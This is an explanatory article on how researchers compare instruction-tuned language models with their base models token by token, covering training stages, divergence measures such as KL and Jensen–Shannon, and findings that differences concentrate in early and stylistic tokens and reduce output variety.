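# Where and why instruction-tuned language models diverge from their base models, token by token

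## What are base and instruction-tuned models, and how can they be compared at a single token?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train the network to predict the next word across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further on example conversations, human judgements or problems with checkable answers, which produces a tuned model. A tuned model that follows instructions and converses is a chat model, and one that writes out long working before it answers is a reasoning model. Because both phases of training use the same network, the base model and the tuned model can process exactly the same text. To find out what the second phase changed, researchers give both models the same words and record where their predictions for the next word differ.

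### Tokens and next-token distributions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, while rarer words and words in other languages often break into several. A twelve-word German title becomes 27 tokens in an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, usually with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given some text, called the prefix, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

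Jurafsky and Martin work through a case with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The softmax function turns the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. The program can also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally probable.

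Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the four-word distribution above has an entropy of 1.21, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely words, so the model is uncertain. Suppose instead that the prefix is a partial answer about the author of *The Origin of Species* that ends with "Charles", and that a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "Darwin" and 0.01 to each of three other tokens. The entropy is then 0.17, so the model is confident. Entropy is often high because several continuations would do equally well, rather than because the model lacks a fact.

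### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely, and on the web one question often follows another. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two failures of early GPT models. One, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced another request, about the theory of gravity. The other, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, wrote in English that the small dog crossed the road. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four such failures: base models repeat the question, add more questions, supply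 more context for the question, or answer it in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

A base model often contains the knowledge needed to answer a question even when it doesn't answer it. If the prompt puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model is likely to answer, because its training data contain many lists of questions with their answers. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert compares how two models complete the sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version of it, also names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Lambert notes that newer base models are more flexible because of better data and midtraining (a late stage of pretraining on selected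 material), so a recent one may respond more like an assistant than these examples suggest.

### What the further training changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the original exercise on new material. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to predict each response token y_t from the instruction x and the response tokens before it. Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_t−1)

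which is the same loss as in pretraining, except that the instruction's own tokens do not count towards it. The model therefore learns to respond and does not learn to write users' questions. The adjustment is also gentler. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak step size of training fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, according to the RLHF Book. And the material is scarce by comparison: Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, puts the SFT data of Tülu 3 at about 300 million tokens, whereas the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B took more than 15 trillion. That is roughly one token in 50,000.

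Preference training starts from comparisons. People, or another model, see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives a response y a score r(x, y), so that the probability of the preferred response winning is σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes responses of its own, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely while a penalty holds the model near its starting point. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from that of the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It works directly on the pairs and minimises

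L = −log σ( β log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one and p_ref the starting model. In plain terms, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, counting from where the model began. In both methods the judgement covers a whole response, and nobody marks which of its tokens were good.

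Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as Lambert describes it in *Lecture 10*, keeps the RLHF loop but replaces the reward model with a checking program. The model attempts problems, typically in mathematics or programming. The program tests each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program can also check formal requirements, such as whether an essay contains certain keywords or has more than 30 sentences. Many recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing explicitly keeps the model close to it.

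Released models have often gone through several of these stages, so comparing them with their base models measures the stages' combined effect. Researchers can separate the stages only if the developer publishes the intermediate versions, or if they apply a single method to a base model themselves. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses the second approach, studying models trained with RLVR directly from the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

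Tuned models also take their input in a set format. A chat template turns a conversation into one string of tokens, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The string stops just after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces the marker that closes it. The markers vary between model families, and they are unfamiliar text to a base model whose training data included no chat templates.

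This training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, but leaves the arrangement of layers unchanged. Every ordinary token also keeps its place in the vocabulary, though developers sometimes add a few tokens for the template's markers. The probability that the base model gives to "Paris" can therefore be compared directly with the probability that the tuned model gives it. Two unrelated models may split the same sentence into different tokens, so their probabilities may not match up this way.

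### Scoring one response with both models

The basic procedure comes from Lin and colleagues. They have the tuned model answer a question by greedy decoding. At each position in the response, they feed the question and the response so far to the base model and record its next-token distribution beside the tuned model's. The next prefix always contains the tuned model's token, even if the base model would have picked another. Pretraining likewise conditions each prediction on the actual text rather than on the model's own predictions. Because each prediction depends only on the tokens before it, a single run of the network over the full response yields the distributions at all positions. Lambert's version takes a few lines of code, which generate the tokens, run them through both models and look up the probability each model gave to them.

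One of the questions of Lin and colleagues was "Who created the Superman cartoon character?" The chat version of Llama 2 opened with "Thank you for asking!" and named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book". At that point the two models gave these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| artists | 13.19% | 48.35% |
| writers | 58.21% | 45.42% |
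| cre (the start of "creators") | 16.42% | 3.29% |
| authors | 5.95% | 2.77% |
| fans | 4.56% | below the top five |

The base model's top token is "writers" and the chat model's is "artists", so the models disagree, but only mildly. The chat model gave "writers" almost the same probability as "artists", and its response continued as "artists and writers", so the models differ only in the order of the two words. Both models are fairly uncertain here, since the five most probable tokens alone contribute 1.19 to the base model's entropy and 0.93 to the chat model's.

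The example also shows a limit of the method. The base model made its prediction after a polite opening and two correct names that the chat model had supplied. On its own, it might have written another question. The comparison measures how well the base model's predictions agree with a given text at each token, which gives little indication of how much two freely written responses would differ. *Sparse but Critical* therefore describes the tuned model's response as a reference path, and the differences along it as the changes the base model would need to follow that path.

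A second difficulty is that the two models may get different prompts. Lin and colleagues prompted each model in a format that suited it. The chat model got its official template, with a long system message about being helpful, honest and safe, while the base model got a plain layout with the headings "Query" and "Answer". Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the system message instead of the training. *Sparse but Critical* avoids this problem by evaluating both models on identical prefixes.

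With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 tokens yields 100 million probabilities per model, so researchers often save storage by keeping only the most probable tokens at each position. *Sparse but Critical* does this for most of its comparisons and checks the results against estimates of the full distributions.

Later work has used the same procedure with few changes. *Nudging* (2024) applied it to three pairs of models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on 200 examples each of school mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used it to compare a base model with its versions after SFT and after reinforcement learning.

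### What the comparison adds, and which models allow it

Most evaluations of further training measure whole responses, using metrics such as the number of correct answers, the reward or the length of the text. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems before training and 60% after. Its behaviour has changed, but we can't tell from the scores whether it now words every sentence differently or makes only a handful of different choices per page. A token-level comparison can distinguish these cases because it shows where in the text the choices differ.

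Comparing the two models at a single token requires the full next-token distributions of both, which in practice means using open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Companies with closed models rarely publish the base model behind an assistant, and they reveal at most part of the assistant's own probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request for the 20 most probable tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, an older and smaller model. For the GPT-5 series, a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support such requests. Another user, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The research therefore relies on open families such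 as Llama, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, which include both base and tuned models.

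## How is disagreement at one token measured?

Researchers reduce the two models' next-token distributions at a position to a single number, and their choice of measure affects which positions count as different. Some measures are based only on the tuned model's most likely token, while others compare the full distributions.

In the formulas below, b(v) is the base model's probability for a token v, t(v) is the tuned model's, and y is the tuned model's top token. The logarithms are natural, which gives results in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. Three invented positions, with a vocabulary of only three tokens, show how the measures behave:

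| Position | Base model's X, Y, Z | Tuned model's X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| B | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| C | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |

At A, both models give X the highest probability, and the tuned model gives it a higher probability than the base model does. At B, the base model gives X and Y nearly equal probabilities, while the tuned model clearly favours Y. At C, the base model gives X a high probability, but the tuned model ranks Y first.

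### Measures that use only the tuned model's top token

The simplest test is whether the two models have the same top token. They agree at A and disagree at B and C. Over a whole text, the agreement rate is the share of positions where greedy decoding would pick the same token for both models, given the same prefix.

The base rank of y is its place in the base model's ordering, or 1 plus the number of tokens v for which b(v) is greater than b(y). Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3. They reason that the base model could still easily sample a marginal token but would rarely sample a shifted one. Position A is unshifted, while B and C are marginal, each with a base rank of 2. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) uses a related measure, the rank shift, which is the difference between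 a token's ranks under the two models.

The base probability b(y) is 0.33 at B and 0.06 at C, so the base model would sample Y about a third of the time at B and about once in 17 attempts at C. The reasoning behind the marginal class therefore applies to B but not to C.

The log-probability difference compares the two models' probabilities for the same token:

log t(y) − log b(y)

At C the tuned model gives Y 15 times the probability that the base model does, so the difference in log probability is 2.71. The difference is 1.00 at B and 0.09 at A. Researchers can calculate it for any token. It is negative when the tuned model gives the token a lower probability than the base model does, as with X at C, where it is −2.89.

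### Measures that use both distributions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-probability difference over all tokens, weighted by the first model's probabilities:

KL(tuned‖base) = Σ t(v) log [t(v) / b(v)]

At C, the KL divergence is 0.90 × 2.708 − 0.05 × 2.890 + 0.05 × 0.223 = 2.30. It is 0.05 at A and 0.71 at B. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

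Swapping the models gives a different quantity:

KL(base‖tuned) = Σ b(v) log [b(v) / t(v)]

Its values at the three positions are 0.09, 0.94 and 2.43, not far from the others, but the two directions can differ much more. Suppose the tuned model at B gave Y a probability of 0.998 and each of the other two tokens 0.001. KL(tuned‖base) would rise only to 1.09, because the base model already gives Y a fairly high probability. KL(base‖tuned) would rise to 3.53, because the tuned model would give almost no probability to two tokens that together make up two-thirds of the base model's picks. Many papers call one direction "forward" and the other "reverse", but they don't all use the labels in the same way. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls KL(base‖tuned) the reverse KL, whereas work on RLHF usually gives that name to KL(tuned‖base).

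The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the question of direction by comparing each model with their average, m(v) = ½ [b(v) + t(v)]:

JS = ½ KL(base‖m) + ½ KL(tuned‖m)

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, write the Jensen-Shannon divergence equivalently as the entropy of m minus the average of the two models' entropies. It cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, which it reaches only when no token has a nonzero probability under both models. *Sparse but Critical* prefers it to KL because it is symmetric, because its upper limit keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average, and because it stays finite when one model gives a token a probability of zero. The divergence is 0.02 at A, 0.19 at B and 0.45 at C.

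Shen and colleagues mainly use cross-entropy:

CE = −Σ b(v) log t(v) = H(base) + KL(base‖tuned)

H(base) is the base model's entropy. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the base model's choices are, on average, under the tuned model. At B, cross-entropy is 2.04, and more than half of that (1.10) is the base model's own entropy, which complicates any test of whether the base model's uncertainty predicts disagreement.

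Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, go the other way and divide by uncertainty:

score = KL / [H(base) + H(tuned)]

The tool was meant to audit new model versions by picking out positions where the models actively disagree and skipping those where both are unsure. With KL(tuned‖base) as the numerator, C scores about six times as high as B, compared with about three times for KL alone.

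| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top token | yes | no | no |
| Base rank of y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Base probability of y | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Log-probability difference for y | 0.09 | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| KL(tuned‖base) | 0.05 | 0.71 | 2.30 |
| KL(base‖tuned) | 0.09 | 0.94 | 2.43 |
| JS divergence | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.48 | 2.04 | 2.82 |
| KL(tuned‖base) / sum of entropies | 0.10 | 0.48 | 2.93 |

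Top-token agreement and base rank don't distinguish B from C. At B, the tuned model picks among tokens that the base model rated about equally likely, while at C it picks a different token from the one the base model confidently predicted.

### From one position to a whole response

KL divergence also applies to whole responses, but nobody can calculate it exactly for them because there are infinitely many possible responses. The usual estimate samples responses from the first model and adds up the log-probability differences of their tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can even be negative. At position C, for example, the tuned model writes X one time in 20, and when it does, that token contributes −2.89. The paper's method keeps the sampled responses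 but calculates the exact KL over the full vocabulary at each position. The paper proves that the result is still right on average and never noisier than the simple estimate.

*Sparse but Critical* proves that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at each position, provided that the first model writes the text. The JS divergence has no such simple sum, because its exact version weights the two models differently at every position, according to how likely each was to have produced the prefix.

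Another method takes less computation because it needs only the log-probability each model gives to each token in the text. The machine-learning library PyTorch has a function for this, *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which returns exp(d) − 1 − d for each token, where d is log b(v) − log t(v) if the tuned model generated the text. The result is never negative. At position C it is 1.77 for Y and 14.11 for X, and the average over the tuned model's choices is 2.30, the correct KL divergence. According to the documentation, the estimate is valid only for tokens sampled from the stated model. If the base model had generated the text, the same formula would average about 12.8 at position C, which matches neither of the two KL divergences.

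### Whose text the models read

The choice of text also affects what a difference means. Lin and colleagues and *Sparse but Critical* use the tuned model's responses, whereas Shen and colleagues use the base model's and measure where the tuned model would depart from them. Both approaches compare the models on the same prefix at the first token, but on different prefixes after that. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a base model working on a problem about goals in a football match gives one wrong answer after another, then repeats the same solution endlessly. Partway through such a text, the tuned model may well give a high probability to a correction. That disagreement is real, but it might never come up in a response the tuned model wrote itself.

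The measurement also depends on the decoding method. Lin and colleagues use greedy decoding, so every token in their text is the tuned model's top token. A sampled token sometimes isn't, and its base rank can then differ from that of y. Greedy text is also a single path rather than a random sample, so summing the KL divergences along it does not estimate the KL divergence over whole responses.

Disagreement can be measured on text that neither model wrote. Li and colleagues ran two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2, and used the number of strong disagreements to estimate whether a solution was correct. Both Qwen models were tuned and they differed in size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues' main experiments compare a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a reasoning model of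 8 billion, so some of the disagreement they measure must come from size.

### The prompt given to the base model

A base model's predictions depend heavily on how the prompt presents the task. Lin and colleagues chose their plain layout with headings because it produced better answers than the alternatives they tried. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that whether base models completed a sentence about a fact correctly often depended on its wording. The study therefore limited its token-level comparison to facts that the base model completed correctly more than 75% of the time across samples and wordings, and used the most successful wording for each topic.

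A poor prompt creates disagreement unrelated to what the tuned model learned in training. The effect is probably largest in the first few tokens, because the base model can soon infer from the response itself what kind of text it is continuing. Giving both models the same prompt does not fully solve the problem, because a chat template puts the base model at a disadvantage and plain text takes the tuned model outside its usual format. Repeating the measurement in both formats would show how much of the disagreement depends on the format.

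### Cutting off the distributions

Programs that generate text often ignore improbable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. *Sparse but Critical* samples with p = 0.7 and calculates most of its JS divergences on distributions cut off in the same way, so that the divergences reflect the tokens the models could generate.

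At A, truncation leaves both models with only X, so the JS divergence drops from 0.02 to zero. At B, the base model keeps all three tokens and the tuned model only Y, which raises the divergence from 0.19 to 0.32. At C, the base model keeps only X and the tuned model only Y, so the divergence rises from 0.45 to the maximum of 0.69. Truncation shrinks small differences and enlarges big ones, which by itself makes the disagreement look more concentrated. But when *Sparse but Critical* compared the full distributions, most positions still had a divergence near zero, as they did when sampling used a p of 0.8 or 0.9, so truncation did not produce the main result. KL divergence would have been unusable on the truncated distributions, because it is infinite whenever the second model gives zero probability to a token that has a nonzero probability under the first.

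*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* uses a different truncation. It keeps only the ten tokens that the tuned model ranks highest, rescales both models' probabilities over those ten, and then calculates KL(tuned‖base). This is meant to remove filler words such as "the" and "a", which often get a high probability from base models at the start of an answer. Suppose a base model gives 0.90 to "the", 0.08 to "Paris" and 0.02 to "Lyon", while the tuned model gives 0.8 to "Paris", 0.2 to "Lyon" and practically nothing to "the". If "the" is not among the tuned model's top ten tokens, the rescaled distributions are identical and the measured divergence is zero. This suits a study of factual knowledge, but it would remove the change of interest in a study of how chat models word their answers.

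Kempf and colleagues approximate KL from the 20 most probable tokens, which lets them compare two versions of a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### Thresholds and averages

The share of tokens that count as divergent depends on the threshold. *Sparse but Critical* uses a JS divergence of 0.1 to describe the positions, but in its token-replacement experiments the threshold ranges from 0.002 to 0.1, depending on the models and the test. With full distributions, position A would count as divergent at a threshold of 0.002 but not at 0.02.

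Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model family because disagreement is higher in some families than in others. They found that the best threshold varied more from model to model for KL than for JS. For DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions they used a JS threshold of 0.70. This must be in bits, where the maximum is 1, because no position could reach 0.70 in nats. Position C, at 0.65 bits, falls just below the threshold.

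Shen and colleagues use a relative threshold. They collected scores on 500 school mathematics problems and set the threshold so that the top 3% or 5% of positions exceeded it. This fixes the share of flagged positions in advance, at least for the problems used to set it, so that share is not a finding about the models. A position's score also had to stand out from the average of the previous 64 positions. With the same two settings, the reasoning model supplied about 4% and 13% of the tokens when cross-entropy was the measure, and about 8% and 17% with KL(base‖tuned).

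Another problem is that averages hide how differences are distributed across positions. If 950 positions in a 1,000-token response have a KL divergence of 0.001 and the other 50 resemble position C, at 2.30, the average is 0.12. No position has a value near that, and a response with a mild difference at every token could have the same average. Real scores are about this uneven. Shen and colleagues found an average Gini coefficient of 0.936 over six sets of mathematics problems, where 0 means every position has the same score and a value close to 1 means one position has nearly all of the total. Average ranks are even more sensitive to outliers. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one token that the base model ranks 5,000th raises the average by five places. Histograms and percentiles, which *Sparse but Critical* reports, avoid these problems.

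Counts grow with the length of the response. Li and colleagues checked whether their count merely reflected length by dividing it by the number of tokens. Solutions with a higher share of divergent tokens were still less often correct. Accuracy fell from at least 97% in the tenth of solutions with the lowest share to between 45% and 54% in the tenth with the highest, depending on the second model.

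### Different tokens, nearly the same text

Two models can disagree strongly about a token and still write almost the same thing. Kempf and colleagues found a position where one version of Gemini opened a formula with two dollar signs, which put it on its own line, and the other used one, which keeps it within the sentence. Both versions then wrote the same matrix in all 20 continuations sampled from each. In another case, one version marked a heading with "##" and the other with bold type. A tokenizer can also produce such differences, since one model may give more probability to a whole word where the other gives more to its first piece and then completes the same word.

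Conversely, different distributions often lead to the same token. In one replacement experiment in *Sparse but Critical*, the tuned model supplied about 410 tokens per response at positions where the JS divergence was above 0.08. About 130 of them matched the base model's pick.

### Choosing a measure

Top-token agreement and base rank suit questions about greedy decoding. They are easy to interpret, and cutting off improbable tokens barely affects them, but they ignore the size of a change. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 and training swaps those probabilities, the models disagree, although the KL divergence is only 0.0002. At position A the models agree, although the KL divergence is about 250 times as large. The base probability and the log-probability difference capture size and need just one number per model, but they don't show how the remaining probability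 has moved.

KL(tuned‖base) is the natural choice for measuring the total change in a model's responses, because it adds up over positions and corresponds to the penalty in RLHF. KL(base‖tuned) is better for finding options that the tuned model has dropped, but it depends on very small probabilities that truncation removes. JS divergence works well for setting thresholds and comparing models, but it hardly distinguishes a large change from an enormous one. For example, if the tuned model gives a token a probability of 1, lowering the base model's probability for that token from 1% to one in a million raises JS divergence only from 0.67 to 0.69, but raises KL(tuned‖base) from 4.6 to 13.8.

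Cross-entropy is useful for deciding where a stronger model should intervene while a base model writes, since it is high where the base model is likely to choose a token to which the stronger model assigns low probability. But it can mislead as a measure of difference. Two identical models that both had the base distribution at position B would score 1.10, more than twice the score at position A, where the models differ.

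Dividing KL by the entropies finds the clearest conflicts between confident models, but the score rises steeply as both models approach certainty. If one model gave X a probability of 0.98, the other gave Y 0.98, and both gave 0.01 to each of their other two tokens, the KL divergence would be about twice that of position C and the score nearly seven times as high. Models are often this certain about fixed formatting habits, which helps explain why Kempf and colleagues' highest-scoring tokens included so many dollar signs and heading marks.

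## Where do chat models depart from their base models?

Chat models depart from their base models most at the start of a response and at words that set its tone or mark its structure, such as greetings, list openers and disclaimers. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in 2023 in three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. They compared Llama 2 with its official chat version, trained with SFT and RLHF, and with Vicuna, trained with SFT alone. They also compared Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, another SFT model. The chat models answered 1,000 instructions by greedy decoding. About 800 came from general tests of helpfulness, ranging from everyday advice to programming, and the other 200 were meant to provoke harmful answers.

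For Llama 2, 77.7% of the tokens in the chat model's responses were also the base model's top token, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining 7.8%, which the base model ranked lower than third, were classed as shifted. Across the three pairs, the paper reports a shifted share of 5–7% in its results and 5–8% in its conclusion.

The top tokens still differ at 22.3% of positions, or more than one in five. The Llama 2 chat model's responses averaged 247 words, probably a little over 300 tokens, so a typical response would contain about 70 disagreements, about 25 of them at shifted positions. If the base model decoded greedily on its own, its wording would usually diverge from the chat model's within a few tokens.

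### Which tokens shift

The three pairs had similar lists of frequently shifted tokens. "Thank", "Hello" and "glad" appear in polite openings. "Here" (as in "Here are some") and "1" start lists. "However", "Instead", "sorry" and "cannot" introduce a caveat or a refusal. They are probably frequent partly because of the 200 harmful prompts. "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", starts a closing reminder.

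In the paper's main example, the Llama 2 chat model answers a question about dogs. Its response begins "Thank you for asking! The", and the shifted positions are mostly in stock phrases like this. The answer, "Chihuahua", is at an unshifted position, as are most of the details about the breed's weight and length. The base model can write the answer fluently when given the question and those opening words. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge comes from pretraining and that further training mainly teaches an assistant's manner, a view known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

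If the shifted tokens reflect a shared style, small and large chat models should choose similar ones. *Nudging* tested this on the same kind of open-ended instructions. At about 70% of shifted positions, the top token of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was among the top three of the 7-billion version. The figure was 60% for Gemma 2 (27 and 2 billion parameters) and 47% for OLMo (7 and 1 billion). A shared style therefore fits the results for Llama and Gemma better than those for OLMo.

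### Why the models converge along a response

Lin and colleagues also averaged three measures at each token position in the response. KL divergence fell as the response went on. The base model's probability for the chat model's token rose, approaching 1 at the latest positions, and that token's average rank among the base model's predictions dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token. One explanation is that the base model has more assistant-like text in its context as the response grows, so it predicts more of the same. The two models' different prompts may also have widened the gap at the start.

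DPO alone produces a similar curve. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a DPO model with the reference model used in its training and found that KL divergence was high over the early tokens and then fell markedly. Developers usually apply DPO to a model that has already had SFT. If that was the case here, the early peak cannot be due only to a base model's failure to recognise a conversation.

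Part of the fall may have little to do with chat training. Both base and chat models usually become more certain as a text gets longer, and two models that are both nearly certain about the same text will seldom disagree. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, which is *e* raised to the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, so models seem to become more certain simply because the context contains more of their own output.

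Divergence may rise again near the end of a response. *Sparse but Critical* found that reasoning models, too, diverge most from their base models at the start, with a small rise near the end. That study measured position as a fraction of the response's length, while Lin and colleagues counted tokens from the start. Counting from the start mixes the endings of short responses with the middles of long ones, which could hide a similar rise in chat models. Lin and colleagues' lists of shifted tokens include words that typically come near the end, such as "Remember".

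### Later measurements and separate training stages

Several later studies applied Lin and colleagues' three classes to other kinds of training. *The Imitation Game* trained models on reasoning problems derived from programming contests. After SFT, 5.5% of tokens were shifted, close to the 2023 figures. After training with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, only 0.2% were. GRPO trains on the model's own responses and SFT on other text, which probably explains much of the difference. The paper's "base" models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model was already tuned, and the two Qwen names normally refer to tuned models too, so the percentages cover only the added stage of training and not any earlier tuning.

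In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied continued pretraining, in which a base model is trained further to predict text from a particular field. When they updated all the weights in the ordinary way, 5.6% of tokens shifted after training on medical material and 4.4% after training on mathematics.

| Further training | Base rank 1 | Base rank 2 or 3 | Base rank above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
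| Llama 2 chat, SFT and RLHF (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning problems (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning problems (*The Imitation Game*) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Continued pretraining, medicine (Zhang and colleagues) | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics (Zhang and colleagues) | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

Continued pretraining is meant to teach a subject, yet it shifts about as small a share of tokens as chat training does. A low percentage is therefore poor evidence that only style has changed, and any argument for that claim has to be based on which tokens shifted. The shifted tokens vary with the training material. Zhang and colleagues used their own method, which trains only newly added layers, and found that 2.2% of tokens shifted after medical training, including "diagnosis" and "prescription", and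 1.2% after mathematical training, including "theorem". In *The Imitation Game*, SFT shifted words typical of the training problems, including "requested", "allowed" and "grid". Greetings are common in Lin and colleagues' lists because developers train chat models to be polite.

The rate at which two models disagree can also vary greatly with the choice of prompts. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the Llama 2 chat model on about 2,700 pairs of biographies, preferring the version with fewer factual errors. Tokens whose rank changed after this training were almost three times as frequent in new biographies as in answers to open-ended questions on other subjects.

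Later studies broadly support the 2023 findings. They again find that around 5% of tokens shift after SFT and that divergence peaks early. But none of them repeats the full comparison on a base model and a chat model released in 2025 or 2026, so the exact percentages still describe small models from 2023. The gap could be smaller in current pairs because newer base models may already respond more like assistants, or larger because newer chat models go through longer and more varied further training.

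### Loss of variety

Chat models are also usually more certain of their predictions than base models. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. They measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of realistic options for the next token. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the chat models. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a chat model.

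The researchers measured each model on its own text, so these figures reflect changes in both the model and the text. In another experiment, they had a small chat model supply a word whenever a 70-billion-parameter base model was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. Some of the certainty of chat models therefore comes from assistant-like wording, which also makes a base model more certain.

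The loss of variety makes chat models less sensitive to sampling settings. On science exam questions, the base Llama 3 70B scored 78.0% at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, but 63.5% when both were set to 1. The chat version fell less, from 78.5% to 75.9%. At the lower temperature, the two models' branching factors on these questions were almost equal, at 1.31 and 1.28, so the gap in branching factor depends heavily on the task and the sampling settings.

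No single stage of training is always responsible. When OLMo 2 models wrote stories, SFT reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter version by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another open set of models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, then to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new comparisons of the model's latest responses avoided part of this second drop.

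Whole responses can also become less varied in content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. Over 15 tasks, the chat model lost 38% of the base model's variety at SFT, another 23 percentage points at DPO and 5 at reinforcement learning, which left 34%. The 38% is a net loss, because the chat model's SFT began from a version that had already lost 62% in training on reasoning text, and the broader chat data restored part of that variety. Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

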